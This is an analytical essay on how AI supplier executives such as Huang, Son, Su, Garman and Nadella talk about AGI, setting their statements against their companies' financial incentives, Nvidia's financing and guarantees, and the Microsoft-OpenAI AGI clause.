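In his keynote at AWS's re:Invent 2025 conference, Garman said that agents would have "as much impact on your business as the Internet or the cloud" and that there would be "billions of agents inside of every company". TechRadar's *The world is not slowing down* (2025) reported these remarks under a headline saying that agents would be bigger than the Internet, which is a stronger claim than the remarks it quotes. Garman didn't say when there would be billions of agents, so nobody can check the forecast.

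A month or so earlier, just after Amazon announced 14,000 job cuts, Garman had been more careful in a conversation with journalists at AWS's headquarters. Nation Thailand's *AWS Chief Garman Projects Job Market Transformation* (2025) quotes him as saying that generative AI would "completely change" every company, industry and job. When asked how large the workforce should be in ten years, he said, "I'm not going to pretend I have any idea," though he was confident that companies would have fewer layers of managers and different roles. He also said that AWS teams whose programmers direct agents had become four or five times as efficient.

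Garman does make forecasts on other subjects. In that conversation he predicted that Amazon's own AI chips and Nvidia's would both be successful in five years. Amazon was working out how much power it would need in 2027 and 2028, and it had announced a transatlantic cable whose capacity it expected to need in 2030. He gives dates for things Amazon has to buy in advance. A cloud company can plan these purchases without deciding whether AGI will exist by then, because its customers pay for computing by the hour or the token either way.

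Amodei predicted in 2025 that new AI systems could eliminate half of entry-level jobs by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' account of the Nadella interview. Unlike that forecast, Garman's claim that "all our jobs are going to change" has no size or deadline, so a modest change to everyone's work would be enough to make it true.

His November 2026 post on AI safety followed a year of incidents in which AI agents broke into computer systems. Hindustan Times reports that he rejected a "kill switch" as the main protection, comparing it to a car's emergency brake, which is a last resort. He wanted companies to limit what each agent may do, usually to less than its operator may do, and to test and monitor the controls. He also warned that "hype" about safety can distract leaders from building better software. The article does not quote him on AGI or when it might come. His proposals concern agents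 that companies already use, so they are compatible with any view of when AGI will arrive, or whether it will.

### AMD's chief executive and the label

AMD designs processors that compete with Nvidia's, including chips that train and run AI models, but the statements by its chief executive, Lisa Su, that reached the press in December 2025 were about demand, not AGI. This suggests that selling AI chips isn't enough to make an executive talk about AGI as Huang does. DIGITIMES reported that Su rejected the idea of an AI bubble at a WIRED event, and Outlook Respawn's *AMD's Lisa Su Denies "AI Bubble" Claims at WIRED interview* (2025) adds that she considered the growing need for hardware structural, not speculative.

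Su came closer to the subject when she said that people should be able to use technology to cure diseases, then added, "I don't know if you call that 'superintelligence.'" PC Gamer understood her to mean that cures may not require AGI or superintelligence, but her quoted words support only the narrower reading that she isn't sure the label fits. She gave no definition or date.

An article about Su in Fortune (2025) quotes Mo Gawdat, a former executive at Google's research laboratory, Google X, who said on a podcast that "AGI is going to be better at everything than humans, including being a CEO." His claim is much bolder than Su's own, and someone searching for her name and "AGI" could easily attribute it to her by mistake.

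### Son's two years

SoftBank's Masayoshi Son speaks both as a supplier and as one of the largest investors in a model developer. SoftBank owns about 90% of Arm, whose processor designs other companies use, and is building data centres. It has also committed about $65 billion to OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Masayoshi Son Calls AI Bubble Talk an 'Insult,' Delays Retiring*. Son told shareholders in June 2026 that he wants SoftBank to be the world's leading provider of AI models, chips, infrastructure and robots, according to the Thai news service RYT9 (2026).

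Earlier that month Son had told CNBC that he expected superintelligence in about two years, or around the middle of 2028. He had previously said it could take up to ten. Asianet Newsable's *Masayoshi Son Believes Superintelligence May Arrive Sooner* reports this second-hand. Unlike most of the statements by Nadella, Garman and Su, Son's included a rough definition, a system "exponentially smarter than all of us". Such an AI would easily pass the exam test Huang described at Stanford, so Son was in effect predicting that AI would reach Huang's target at least eight months before his deadline of March 2029.

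Son's reason was that AI would build OpenAI's next model, because the engineers would no longer be clever enough, and that each model would then produce a better one. This is recursive self-improvement, which an analyst had linked to AGI in a question on Nvidia's August call. For this to happen, AI must be able to build a model without people, and each generation must improve on the last by enough to keep the process accelerating. The second requirement is more doubtful, because even a model built without engineers needs chips, electricity and months of training, any of which can limit the pace. Outsiders can partly check the first requirement long before 2028 by asking OpenAI how much of a new model's development its staff did.

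The same week, Anthropic published a warning about AI that builds its successors and concluded that the world should have the option to slow down or pause. Son started from much the same premise, but his company kept investing.

Son's descriptions of what superintelligence will do for people are hard to reconcile. On 24 June he told shareholders that it would not replace humans but would be "a colleague and a partner". On 14 July, at SoftBank's annual conference in Tokyo, he said that the era in which humans are the highest form of life on Earth would end, for better or worse, and that nobody could stop it. *„Era oamenilor" se apropie de sfârșit* (Moise, 2026), a Romanian account of a Reuters report, says he also predicted 100 trillion AI agents by 2040, more than 10,000 for every person alive. That is consistent with Garman's undated figure, since 50,000 companies with two billion agents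 each would reach the same total.

At the same conference, Son forecast that AI would need $5 trillion of investment a year by 2040 and called questions about a bubble absurd (Stanciuc, 2026, *Masayoshi Son says AI will cost $5tn a year by 2040*). He said the spending would be affordable if AI brought in 20% of the world's economic output by then, but he did not explain how he had arrived at either number. Yet in June, the week of the CNBC interview, he had not ruled out a correction and had mentioned the crash of 1929.

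### How the statements compare

| Executive | What the company sells | Does it build models? | Kind of statement | Definition | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Cloud computing and software | Yes, and it invests in OpenAI | Dismissal of AGI milestones (2025); worry about one dominant model (2026) | Disputes Patel's; prefers economic growth of up to 10% | None, even when Patel asked |
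| Matt Garman, AWS | Cloud computing, partly on Amazon's own chips | Yes | Forecasts about agents and jobs | None | None |
| Lisa Su, AMD | Processors, including AI chips | Not as a main business | Demand forecast; doubt about the word "superintelligence" | None | None |
| Masayoshi Son, SoftBank | Chip designs through Arm; data centres | Aims to, and is a major investor in OpenAI | Date forecast; demand forecast | Superintelligence "exponentially smarter than all of us" | About mid-2028; 2040 for spending and agents |

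Garman and Nadella both avoid giving dates for AGI. Garman talks about agents and changed jobs, but Nadella has said at least as much about economic growth and who will control AI as about agents. Two executives are too few to show that cloud leaders mostly avoid dates and talk about agents and jobs. Google Cloud, Oracle and CoreWeave also rent out computing to AI companies, and their executives may talk differently.

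The evidence also doesn't suggest that cloud companies in particular avoid giving dates, since Su sells chips and gave no date either. Huang and Son, who did give dates, each founded or co-founded their companies, while Nadella, Garman and Su rose to run companies that others had started. Founders may feel freer to speculate in public because investors and boards expect it of them and rarely replace them for it. This is a guess from five cases, worth testing on the heads of Arm, Broadcom, TSMC and IBM.

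"Superintelligence" has become as loosely defined as "AGI". Huang applied it to a self-driving car, while Son means a system far better than everyone at everything. Nadella set conditions for pursuing it without defining it, and Su doubted that it was the right word.

The record should also include executives who gave no date for AGI and explain the circumstances. Nadella's case is the most informative because Patel offered him two dates and he accepted neither. Garman declined to guess about the workforce in ten years, which is a related but different question, and Su was talking about disease. If nobody has asked an executive for a date, their silence isn't evidence of what they think. An executive who was asked may have kept quiet for reasons such as not knowing, not caring about the term, or not wanting to have the answer quoted back to them in 2030.

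### Why headlines are a poor sample

Most people learn of these statements through headlines, and reporters pick striking statements for headlines. As an invented example, suppose supplier executives make 100 public appearances in a year and say in five of them that AGI is near or already here. Reporters write headlines about four of those five, and about four others in which an executive sounded unusually sceptical about AGI. Half of the headlines are then about claims that AGI is near or here, although executives made such claims in only 5% of their appearances. Any newsroom that prefers surprising quotations to dull ones will produce this kind of distortion.

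Searching makes the selection bias worse, because a query such as "CEO says AGI" finds executives who used the term but gives no way to count those who spoke for an hour without using it.

Some headlines have exaggerated what executives said, in both directions. TechRadar's exaggerated Garman's enthusiasm, and Tangermann's *Microsoft CEO Admits That AI Is Generating Basically No Value* exaggerated Nadella's disappointment. In the February 2025 interview, Nadella said that economic growth hadn't shown up yet, not that AI was generating no value, and he described AI as a windfall for companies like his. The Decoder's headline about the same interview, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking"*, stays close to what he said.

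Even people with access to the full transcripts have oversimplified Nadella's comments. In his summary of the February 2025 episode, which had a title about Microsoft's AGI plan, Patel promised to explain why Nadella "doesn't believe in AGI". Nadella had said only that he had trouble with the definitions. Late that year, after the second interview, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI risk, was titled *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*. The post also reports that he said no when Patel asked whether an AI could ever join Microsoft's board. In the transcript, he gives no direct answer and talks about a software assistant that could keep board meetings on topic.

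The post's point is still reasonable, since Nadella plainly doubted that one model would soon do every job. A reader replied that such doubt is compatible with AGI. The reader argued that people are general intelligences, but even if it were cheap to copy a very clever person, nobody would give that one person every job in the economy. Nadella's remarks about many models competing side by side can be read either way. A year later, a headline described him as "AGI-pilled". The two headlines alone suggest a complete reversal, but he objected to the same concentration of power both times.

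Which executives seem to have a view on AGI also depends on who interviews them. Lex Fridman and Patel asked about AGI because the subject interests them and their listeners, so executives who appear on such shows end up on the record. Financial analysts tend to ask about the next few quarters, so an executive who speaks only to analysts may look uninterested in AGI when he has never been asked about it.

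A fairer method is to choose the people and occasions before looking for quotations. A researcher could list the ten or twenty largest suppliers by AI revenue and read the same sources in full for each, such as the last four earnings calls, the main annual conference and the longest interview of the year. The researcher would record every forecast, and also note when executives gave no date or were not asked. This would show how unusual Huang and Son are.

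## Working out what the speaker gains, and how suppliers differ from model developers

Huang and Son run suppliers, while Sam Altman and Dario Amodei run model developers. All four benefit when the public expects a lot from AI, but a chip company and an AI laboratory earn money from different events, so different statements about AGI suit them. A listener who knows which statements suit each company can notice when an executive says something that doesn't.

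### Sales that don't wait for AGI

A supplier earns its money when a customer takes delivery of a chip or rents a server. In the autumn of 2026, Nvidia's customers took an average of 64 days to pay, up from 60, according to *500 Milliarden-Dollar-Versprechen ohne Geldfluss* (2026), a German article that draws on Nvidia's accounts and a Wall Street Journal report. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, Nvidia will keep the money for the chips it delivered in 2026. Any shortfall in revenue will fall on its customers, who bought the chips to earn money from them over several years.

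A model developer spends money first and has to justify it later. One that spends more cash than it takes in, as OpenAI does, needs either models good enough that customers pay more than the computing costs, or investors who believe such models are coming. Forecasting AGI helps persuade those investors, but a failed forecast could make the next round of funding harder to raise.

Suppliers also depend on those investors, though less directly. In August 2026 Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told analysts that venture capital funding for AI had exceeded $400 billion in the first half of the year, compared with $265 billion in all of 2025, and that developers and other start-ups spend roughly 70% of it on computing. Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from customers beyond hyperscalers*, treats the figures as a rebuttal to talk of an AI bubble. The same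 figures imply that around $280 billion of computing purchases depended on investors' expectations rather than on what users paid.

Fortune (2026) reported from the same call that Kress expected AI laboratories to provide about a quarter of Nvidia's business the following year. She called the company's platform "fungible and durable", meaning that other customers could use the chips if one laboratory cut its plans. That is reasonable for a single laboratory, but if investors stopped believing in AGI, the laboratories would all cut back together, and there might be few other buyers.

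### Selling to every side of a race

Suppose three developers each spend $20 billion on chips, hoping to be the first to build AGI. Only one can be first, but the chip supplier takes in $60 billion whoever wins. If the three instead shared a single $20 billion project, the supplier would take in only $20 billion. The supplier therefore gains from the rivalry, and anything that persuades each developer that the others are close to AGI tends to raise its sales.

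In November 2026, Kress listed Nvidia's customers as hyperscalers, frontier laboratories, AI start-ups, enterprises and governments, according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*. Many of them compete with one another. In its August results announcement, Nvidia welcomed the fact that several leading laboratories were expanding at the same time.

Huang could congratulate OpenAI on reaching AGI with little harm to himself, because the next big order might come from a laboratory trying to catch up. A model developer gains most from claiming that AGI is near and that the developer is closer to it than its rivals. Altman would be unlikely to announce that Anthropic had reached AGI, because customers and investors might move to Anthropic.

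A chip supplier can gain whichever model developer wins, but only if the winner uses its chips. Some large customers have their own chips, such as Amazon's Trainium. OpenAI has said it plans to use 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Kress counted about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing in OpenAI's existing and planned commitments. In November an analyst asked Kress whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to defend its market share against customers' own chips, and she avoided the question, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

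A useful check is therefore whether a chip executive ever describes a model that ran on another company's hardware as AGI. The model Huang called AGI in September was trained on Nvidia's. One example doesn't show a pattern, but if Google released a model of similar ability and Huang called that AGI too, his September claim would look less like marketing.

### Why a finish line may be bad for business

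Chip sales depend heavily on how fast computing capacity grows. For example, a cloud company with $600 billion of servers that last six years must spend $100 billion a year on replacements. If it also expands its fleet by a third in one year, it spends another $200 billion, for a total of $300 billion. If it then stops expanding, its spending drops to $100 billion, and the chip supplier loses two-thirds of the business even though the cloud company's customers use as much computing as before.

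If customers came to believe that AGI had been reached, a cloud company would still collect rent on all its hardware, so a chip supplier has more to lose from that belief.

An announcement that AGI had arrived could raise or lower chip orders. Some buyers might want more chips to run it, and others might conclude that the race to train ever larger models was over. An executive who says instead that AI does profitable work today, and would do more with more chips, gives every customer a reason to buy this year and next. Huang argued much the same when he dismissed AGI milestones on Nvidia's August call. He may have been showing restraint, but the remark didn't go against Nvidia's commercial interests. His September post on X gives a count of processors still to come and presents AGI as one stage in a longer programme of purchases.

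Model developers have more use than suppliers for AGI as a goal. Investors who are asked to cover years of losses want to know what the eventual payoff will be, and AGI would be a very large one. A company that isn't yet profitable has a harder time arguing that AI is already useful and profitable.

The forecast date also matters. A cloud manager who expects AGI in three years has a reason to order now, since data centres take years to plan and build, while one who expects it in twenty can wait for better and cheaper chips.

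### Near, but not frightening

If officials come to believe that a few hundred thousand chips can produce a system as capable as a person, they have a stronger case for controlling where the chips go. Export controls already affect Nvidia. Kress told analysts in November that the US Commerce Department had issued new ones that week, though she expected demand to keep the company's results strong. Nvidia's sales forecast for the next quarter assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China.

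Fear of AI can reduce a supplier's sales in other ways, even if what AI can do stays the same. A laboratory that pauses training for safety reasons needs less new computing capacity, and residents who distrust AI may oppose a data centre in their town, leaving a customer with nowhere to install its chips.

A supplier is best off if people think that AGI is close, safe and no threat to their jobs. Huang's statements closely match that interest. He put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at zero and has argued that AI created more work for radiologists. Nadella has complained about companies that announce the end of office jobs and then ask for electricity, which also matches it, since Microsoft needs power and building permits too. However, someone who sincerely thought AI was impressive and harmless would talk the same way, so the match alone doesn't show that either man was insincere.

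Developers' incentives are less clear. A developer that warns its model could be dangerous invites regulation, but it also signals to customers and investors that the model is powerful, and strict rules may hurt small rivals more than large ones. In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown that could cost Anthropic revenue unless its competitors slowed down by the same amount.

| Statement | Likely effect on a chip supplier | Likely effect on a model developer |
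|---|---|---|
| AGI will come within about three years | Customers order early | Investors fund the next model, but may leave if the date passes |
| Another company's model is AGI | Its competitors order more, and so does the winner if it uses the supplier's chips | Customers and investors may move to the other company |
| AGI is a slogan, and AI is profitable now | Customers have a reason to keep buying | Harder to justify large losses |
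| AGI could be dangerous | Export limits, pauses and local opposition | Tighter rules, but also a reputation for powerful models |
| AGI is twenty years away | Customers can wait | Investors may not |

### The size of Nvidia's interest

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the third quarter of its fiscal year 2027, which ended on 25 October 2026. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of that, or 93%. Tom's Hardware gives the split by customer type.

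| Type of customer | Revenue | Share of total | Growth on the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | $60.1 billion | 52% | 71% |
| AI clouds, industrial and enterprise customers | $47.5 billion | 41% | 195% |
| Edge computing (chips outside data centres) | $8.2 billion | 7% | 42% |

A 1% increase in data-centre sales in such a quarter would be worth about $1.1 billion ($107.6 billion × 0.01). Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8%, so about $0.8 billion of that would remain after the direct cost of making the chips. If the increase lasted a full year, it would add around $4.3 billion in sales.

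These sums show why an executive would want people to be enthusiastic about AI, but they don't show that any statement about AGI has ever raised sales. There is good reason to doubt a quick effect, because Kress said that demand far exceeded supply. A burst of enthusiasm in October would have lengthened the queue for chips without adding to that quarter's sales. The benefit would have to come later, through bigger orders or firmer prices.

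More than half of the revenue also came from hyperscalers, which are hard to impress because they run their own AI laboratories and see how much computing their customers use each day. Nadella has said he checks Microsoft's building plans against its inference revenue. A post on X is more likely to influence people with less information of their own, such as small investors, lenders, politicians and companies buying AI for the first time.

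The motive also can't explain why an executive said one thing and not another, because it stays roughly the same from month to month. Huang had as much to gain in August, when he dismissed AGI milestones, as in September, when he announced that AGI had arrived. Lisa Su sells AI chips too but has given no date.

### When the supplier owns part of the customer

A supplier differs less from a model developer when it finances its customers by investing in them, lending to them or guaranteeing their obligations. Nvidia now does this on a very large scale.

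Nvidia's stakes in other companies were worth $109.7 billion on 25 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026). Of that, $44.2 billion was in listed companies and the rest mainly in private ones. The stakes were worth about $35 billion in January, according to the balance sheets Nvidia (2026) filed in August. The company spent $42.4 billion on such stakes in the six months to 26 July, up from $1.2 billion in the same months of 2025. Not all of this money went to AI customers, but some of the start-ups Nvidia backs buy its chips, directly or through cloud companies.

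Nvidia's stakes in AI start-ups affect its profit even when it sells none of them, because rises in their value count as income. These gains added $23.7 billion in those six months, or about 17% of pre-tax income. Investors' opinion of AI start-ups can change in days, and the stakes are worth more if people believe AGI is close. For this part of its income, Nvidia's interest is therefore much like a model developer's.

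Critics use the term "circular dealmaking" when a chip supplier invests in a developer that spends part of the money on the supplier's chips. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a developer that spends 70% of it on computing, and three-eighths of that spending reaches Nvidia after the cloud company and server maker have taken their shares. Nvidia then gets back about $2.6 billion in chip sales and still owns its stake. The chips are real and somebody uses them, but Nvidia has paid for some of the demand itself, so its sales figures are weaker evidence of what users want.

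Guarantees involve no payment at first. Typically, a neocloud, a young cloud company that specialises in renting out AI chips, wants to lease a data centre, but the owner doubts that the neocloud will last long enough to pay the rent. Nvidia promises to pay if the neocloud can't. The owner then builds the data centre, and the neocloud moves in and buys Nvidia's chips. Observer's *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026) quotes Nvidia's filing on such promises, which cover "land, power, and shell", meaning the site, its electricity supply and the building.

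Suppose Nvidia makes about $750 million of gross profit on a neocloud's $1 billion chip order and guarantees the neocloud's $500 million lease. If the neocloud has a 10% chance of failing, and a new tenant would recover half of the loss, the guarantee's expected cost is only $25 million. But neoclouds would tend to fail together. In a slump, Nvidia would have to pay out on several guarantees in the same year, while new tenants were scarce and its chip sales were falling.

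At the end of October, Nvidia's maximum exposure under guarantees was $118 billion, about 1.8 times its net profit for the quarter. Of this, $105 billion supports a single data-centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases, according to Tom's Hardware. The German article reports that Nvidia had not yet paid anything under its guarantees. Even so, Nvidia now has a direct stake in whether OpenAI can pay its rent into the 2040s.

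Nvidia has also signed $32 billion of agreements that guarantee neoclouds a minimum income for part of their capacity and give Nvidia a share of the rent above that minimum. The guarantees take effect only once the neocloud has financing and its data centre is running. Other chip companies make similar arrangements. Broadcom, which helps other companies design their own AI chips, reportedly guaranteed about 85% of a $35 billion deal for Anthropic, or roughly $30 billion.

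So the incentives behind Huang's 2026 statements differ from those of earlier years. Until recently, Nvidia could expect to profit from almost any well-funded AI race. By the time Huang said that AGI had arrived, Nvidia's profits depended partly on how well particular AI companies, including OpenAI, did.

Cloud companies are also mixed cases. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI as part of the deal that included the Trainium chips. Google's executives also run a model developer, which gives them a developer's reasons to favour one winner. Microsoft is the most complicated case because it is OpenAI's cloud supplier, shareholder, creditor and competitor. Its stake in OpenAI was worth $135 billion in April 2026, so a 1% rise in OpenAI's value would add $1.35 billion. It also recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to Prior (2026) in the Foreign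 Policy Journal, and OpenAI owed it $6.0 billion at the end of that year, equal to about three months of that revenue. Microsoft has also been building its own frontier models, according to *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026).

### The clause that made AGI expensive for Microsoft

For several years Microsoft also had a contractual reason not to want anyone to declare AGI. A clause in its agreement with OpenAI would have ended its access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI created AGI, which the contract defined in nearly the same words as OpenAI's charter. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) describes the clause and its removal.

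"Most economically valuable work" is hard to measure, and the companies seem to have wanted a firmer test. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that they had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profit. Neither company published the text, so this remains a press report. If it was correct, the contract's definition of AGI had little to do with what a model could do. OpenAI, which was losing billions of dollars a year, could have built a system that passed every exam and still been years away from the threshold.

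OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement in October 2025. The new terms required a panel of experts to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel did so, according to Microsoft (2025). OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI without OpenAI.

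OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its product revenue, so the clause was worth roughly $2.6 billion a year, based on the $13 billion that OpenAI reportedly took in during 2025. That amount would grow with OpenAI's sales. OpenAI therefore had a reason to want AGI declared early, while Microsoft had a reason to want it declared late or never. Microsoft's cloud income from OpenAI was much larger than its revenue share, and a declaration would not obviously have affected it.

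On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the definition of AGI in their contract and the process for determining whether it had been reached were unchanged, but two months later they dropped the AGI clause. Under the April announcement, OpenAI's payments would run to 2030, with a cap on the total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026), a software developer who compared the successive statements, pointed out that this phrase was new. Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 but lost its exclusivity (Microsoft, 2026). The Decoder noted that Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times that it had given up "exclusivity in return for certainty".

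According to the April announcement, Microsoft would "continue" to have its licence through 2032. This wording suggests that the October revision had already protected most of Microsoft's access to the models, and that by early 2026 the revenue share was the main thing a declaration of AGI would have put at risk.

When Nadella dismissed self-declared AGI milestones in February 2025, Microsoft could have lost money and technology if OpenAI had declared AGI. The dismissal suited Microsoft, though he may well have believed his argument about economic growth. By the time he called himself "AGI-pilled", the clause had been gone for seven months and the phrase carried no contractual risk. Two remarks and one contract don't prove that the clause shaped his language, since AI also improved a great deal in between, but they do show that a supplier can profit from playing AGI down.

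Neither Huang's post in September 2026 nor the "AGI era" that OpenAI's president, Brockman, announced that month could trigger anything in the Microsoft contract. A year earlier, Brockman's announcement might have started a dispute over billions of dollars.

### November 2026

Kress ran Nvidia for eleven days in November, between Huang's resignation and his return. On 17 November, Nvidia's chair said the board did not intend to reinstate Huang (Mint, *Nvidia Q3 results FY27*, 2026). Six days later, Nvidia announced that he was back.

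Nvidia's shares rose 31%, from $125.53 at the close on the Friday before his return to $165.05 at the close on the Monday. The rise added about $950 billion to the company's market value, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA Lost $2.75T in 45 Days, Then Shares Surged 31%* (2026), but the price was still 31% below its record close of $239.24 on 6 October. Investors had begun selling technology shares before he left, partly because they were worried about debt.

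Much of investors' concern was about customer financing. "Anyone who takes over is going to have a lower risk threshold than Jensen," a bond fund manager said in CNA's *Nvidia turmoil marks the end of easy money for the AI trade*. The neocloud CoreWeave had borrowed at 9.625% in June. By mid-November its bonds had fallen so far that a new buyer could earn nearly 15%. Nvidia owns shares in CoreWeave and has agreed to buy its unsold computing capacity until April 2032, so investors had reason to connect the two companies. Shares in Nebius, a neocloud in which Nvidia had said in March it would invest $2 billion, had fallen 57% since 6 October.

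As interim chief executive, Kress told analysts that Nvidia was "taking a very strong look" at which companies it would help to finance. In August, Huang had obtained statements of intent from firms including Apollo, Blackstone and Goldman Sachs to provide up to $500 billion for customers' chip purchases, but no money had moved by November. Huang had offered to guarantee up to 25% of a project's cost, but investors wanted more than that for weaker borrowers.

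On the day of Huang's return, CoreWeave rose 20%, the memory maker Micron 18% and Microsoft 2.6%, according to Morningstar's *AI Stocks Surge After Huang Returns to Nvidia* (2026). Anthropic, which had listed its shares a few days earlier, fell 3.8%. This fits the idea that suppliers and developers have different interests, but one day's trading in a newly listed share is weak evidence.

These events aren't evidence of whether Huang is right about AGI, because GPT-6 Astra's abilities didn't change between Monday and Friday. Investors were reacting to who would run Nvidia, whether it would keep supporting its customers and how regulators might respond, so the $950 billion doesn't measure the value of his statements about AGI either.

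The episode does show that the share price is a far larger financial interest than one quarter's sales. At $165.05 a share, with about 24.1 billion shares outstanding, Nvidia was worth roughly $4 trillion, so a 1% change in the price was worth about $40 billion to its shareholders. For every 1% of the company that an executive owns, a $1 rise in the share price is worth $241 million. An assessment of what a speaker gains should therefore include the speaker's own shareholding as well as the company's sales.

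Finding out whether an AGI claim ever moved the share price would be difficult. Huang's "AGI has arrived" post appeared on the Sunday of a US holiday weekend, three days after OpenAI began releasing the model he was praising. Any change in the price when trading resumed on Tuesday could have come from the model, the post or something else.

### What suppliers can lose

Suppliers can reply that a company planning to sell chips for decades doesn't want its customers to buy more than they can use, because customers who over-order stop ordering later and leave the supplier with stock it cannot sell. Nvidia's inventories rose from $21.4 billion in January 2026 to $31.6 billion in July, and it has promised to buy far more from its own suppliers. Its guarantees would add to the losses if customers failed. Executives who are wrong too often also lose the trust of the customers and lenders they depend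 on.

Some of Nvidia's behaviour supports this reply. In late 2026 it was absorbing higher component costs to honour orders at agreed prices, and it expected its gross margin to drop from 74.8% to between 71% and 72%. On forecast quarterly sales of $130 billion, a fall of about three percentage points costs roughly $4 billion. Contracts may have obliged it to keep some of those prices, but a company interested only in the next quarter would have pushed harder to raise them.

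The reply is strongest for statements that can be checked. If an executive exaggerates orders, the truth will become clear in the company's accounts within months, and shareholders can sue. Claims about AGI carry much less of that risk. Customers can't return servers because the "AGI" in an executive's speech turned out to mean something modest. A supplier that overstates progress also gets some of the benefit immediately, while the eventual damage is shared by the whole industry.

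Huang's language roughly followed that difference in risk, since his September post on X lacked the qualifications he had used on the August earnings call. But in its August filing, Nvidia lists his X account among the channels it uses to inform investors and warns that what appears there may be material to them. An investor could fairly treat the post as a communication from Nvidia, but it contains no definition to hold the company to.

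## Separating a forecast of AGI from a forecast of demand

Huang's September post on AGI gave investors nothing to check, but Nvidia's statements about future sales come with dates, dollar amounts and contracts. Since executives often combine the two, four steps help to keep them apart:

1. Write down what must be true for the demand forecast to hold.
2. Ask whether the arrival of AGI is one of those conditions.
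3. Look for money that somebody has already committed and would lose if the forecast failed.
4. Ask what that money is evidence of.

The second step needs some care, because people who believe in AGI may buy chips whether or not it ever arrives.

### What $3 trillion a year would take

On an earnings call in November 2025, Nvidia's executives forecast that the industry would spend $3 trillion to $4 trillion a year on AI infrastructure by the end of the decade, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025). Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate*, an analysts' note on the August 2026 results, also gives that range as Nvidia's view for 2030.

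The forecast requires spending to keep growing quickly. On the August call, Kress expected the five largest hyperscalers to spend nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027, according to Statementdog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2027 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript in English and Chinese. From $1.3 trillion, spending would have to rise by 32% a year for three years to reach $3 trillion, or by 45% a year to reach $4 trillion. Morningstar thought the market expected only about $1 trillion in 2027, and from there the rates would be 44% and 59%. All of these rates are below the more than 60% growth Kress expected in 2027. Other companies also build AI infrastructure, so the required growth is somewhat lower.

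Builders would also need enough sites with electricity. Huang told analysts that a gigawatt of data centre now costs about $60 billion. At that price, $3 trillion to $4 trillion a year would pay for 50 to 67 gigawatts, or 12 to 16 campuses the size of the Ohio campus that OpenAI will lease. Huang said that land, power and buildings often take two or three years to secure.

Finally, somebody has to pay for what the machines produce. Four trillion dollars is more than 3% of annual world output, and AI would have to do a great deal of paid work to earn that back every year, though far less than the "most economically valuable work" in the OpenAI charter's definition of AGI. Nvidia's forecast therefore requires wider use of AI, and probably better AI, but not AGI. Larger demand forecasts depend more on progress in AI. Son's forecast of $5 trillion a year was based on AI bringing in 20% of the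 world's output, and it is hard to see how AI could do that without coming close to the charter's definition.

### Agents, engineers and tokens

Joseph Moore, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked Huang in August why he was confident about the following year's sales. Huang replied that AI had become useful and that an agent needs "probably 15 times to 100 times" as much computing as a person using the same technology, depending on the problem. An agent works through many rounds of planning and tool use, and each round uses tokens. Huang also mentioned customers outside the big cloud companies, who want complete systems and can't build their own, but he didn't mention AGI.

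Computing can grow 15-fold without spending growing as much, because tokens are getting cheaper. On the same call, Kress said that Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system, cuts the cost of a token 35-fold compared with Grace Blackwell Ultra. If an agent uses 15 times as many tokens at a thirty-fifth of the cost, its task costs less than half as much as the person's did. If it uses 100 times as many, the task costs nearly three times as much. Both figures come from Nvidia, and a 35-fold saving is probably a best case.

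Total spending depends on how many tasks people hand over to agents, and Huang gave no number for that. It also depends on which model they use, as the token counts in Snorkel AI's results show.

When Nvidia (2026) announced its August results, Huang said that AI's tokens were "productive and profitable" and repeated his slogan, "Now, compute is revenue". Compute will keep producing revenue only if users keep paying enough for tokens. The best evidence that they will is the cloud industry's backlog of orders, which Kress put at more than $2 trillion, but part of that backlog comes from developers, such as OpenAI, that still rely on investors to pay their bills.

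Huang's remark that an engineer on $500,000 a year should use at least $250,000 worth of tokens describes what he wants from his staff and can't be checked as a prediction. It could be turned into a prediction about total spending. Twelve million engineers spending at that rate would bring in $3 trillion a year, but the habit would have to spread far beyond the few people who earn such salaries. The remark also assumes that the engineer still has a job, so the comparison between salary and token spending would not apply if AI could do all of the engineer's work.

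### Demand if progress stopped

Matt Garman of AWS has made the demand forecast that is easiest to separate from AGI. In mid-March 2026 he told CNN that there was enough pent-up demand to keep Amazon's cloud tools busy for the next five to ten years even if the technology stopped advancing (Eadicicco, *Amazon's big bet in AI has been 20 years in the making*). This is the reporter's paraphrase, and the article gives no figures for the demand. But the forecast can't depend on AGI, because it is meant to hold even without further progress.

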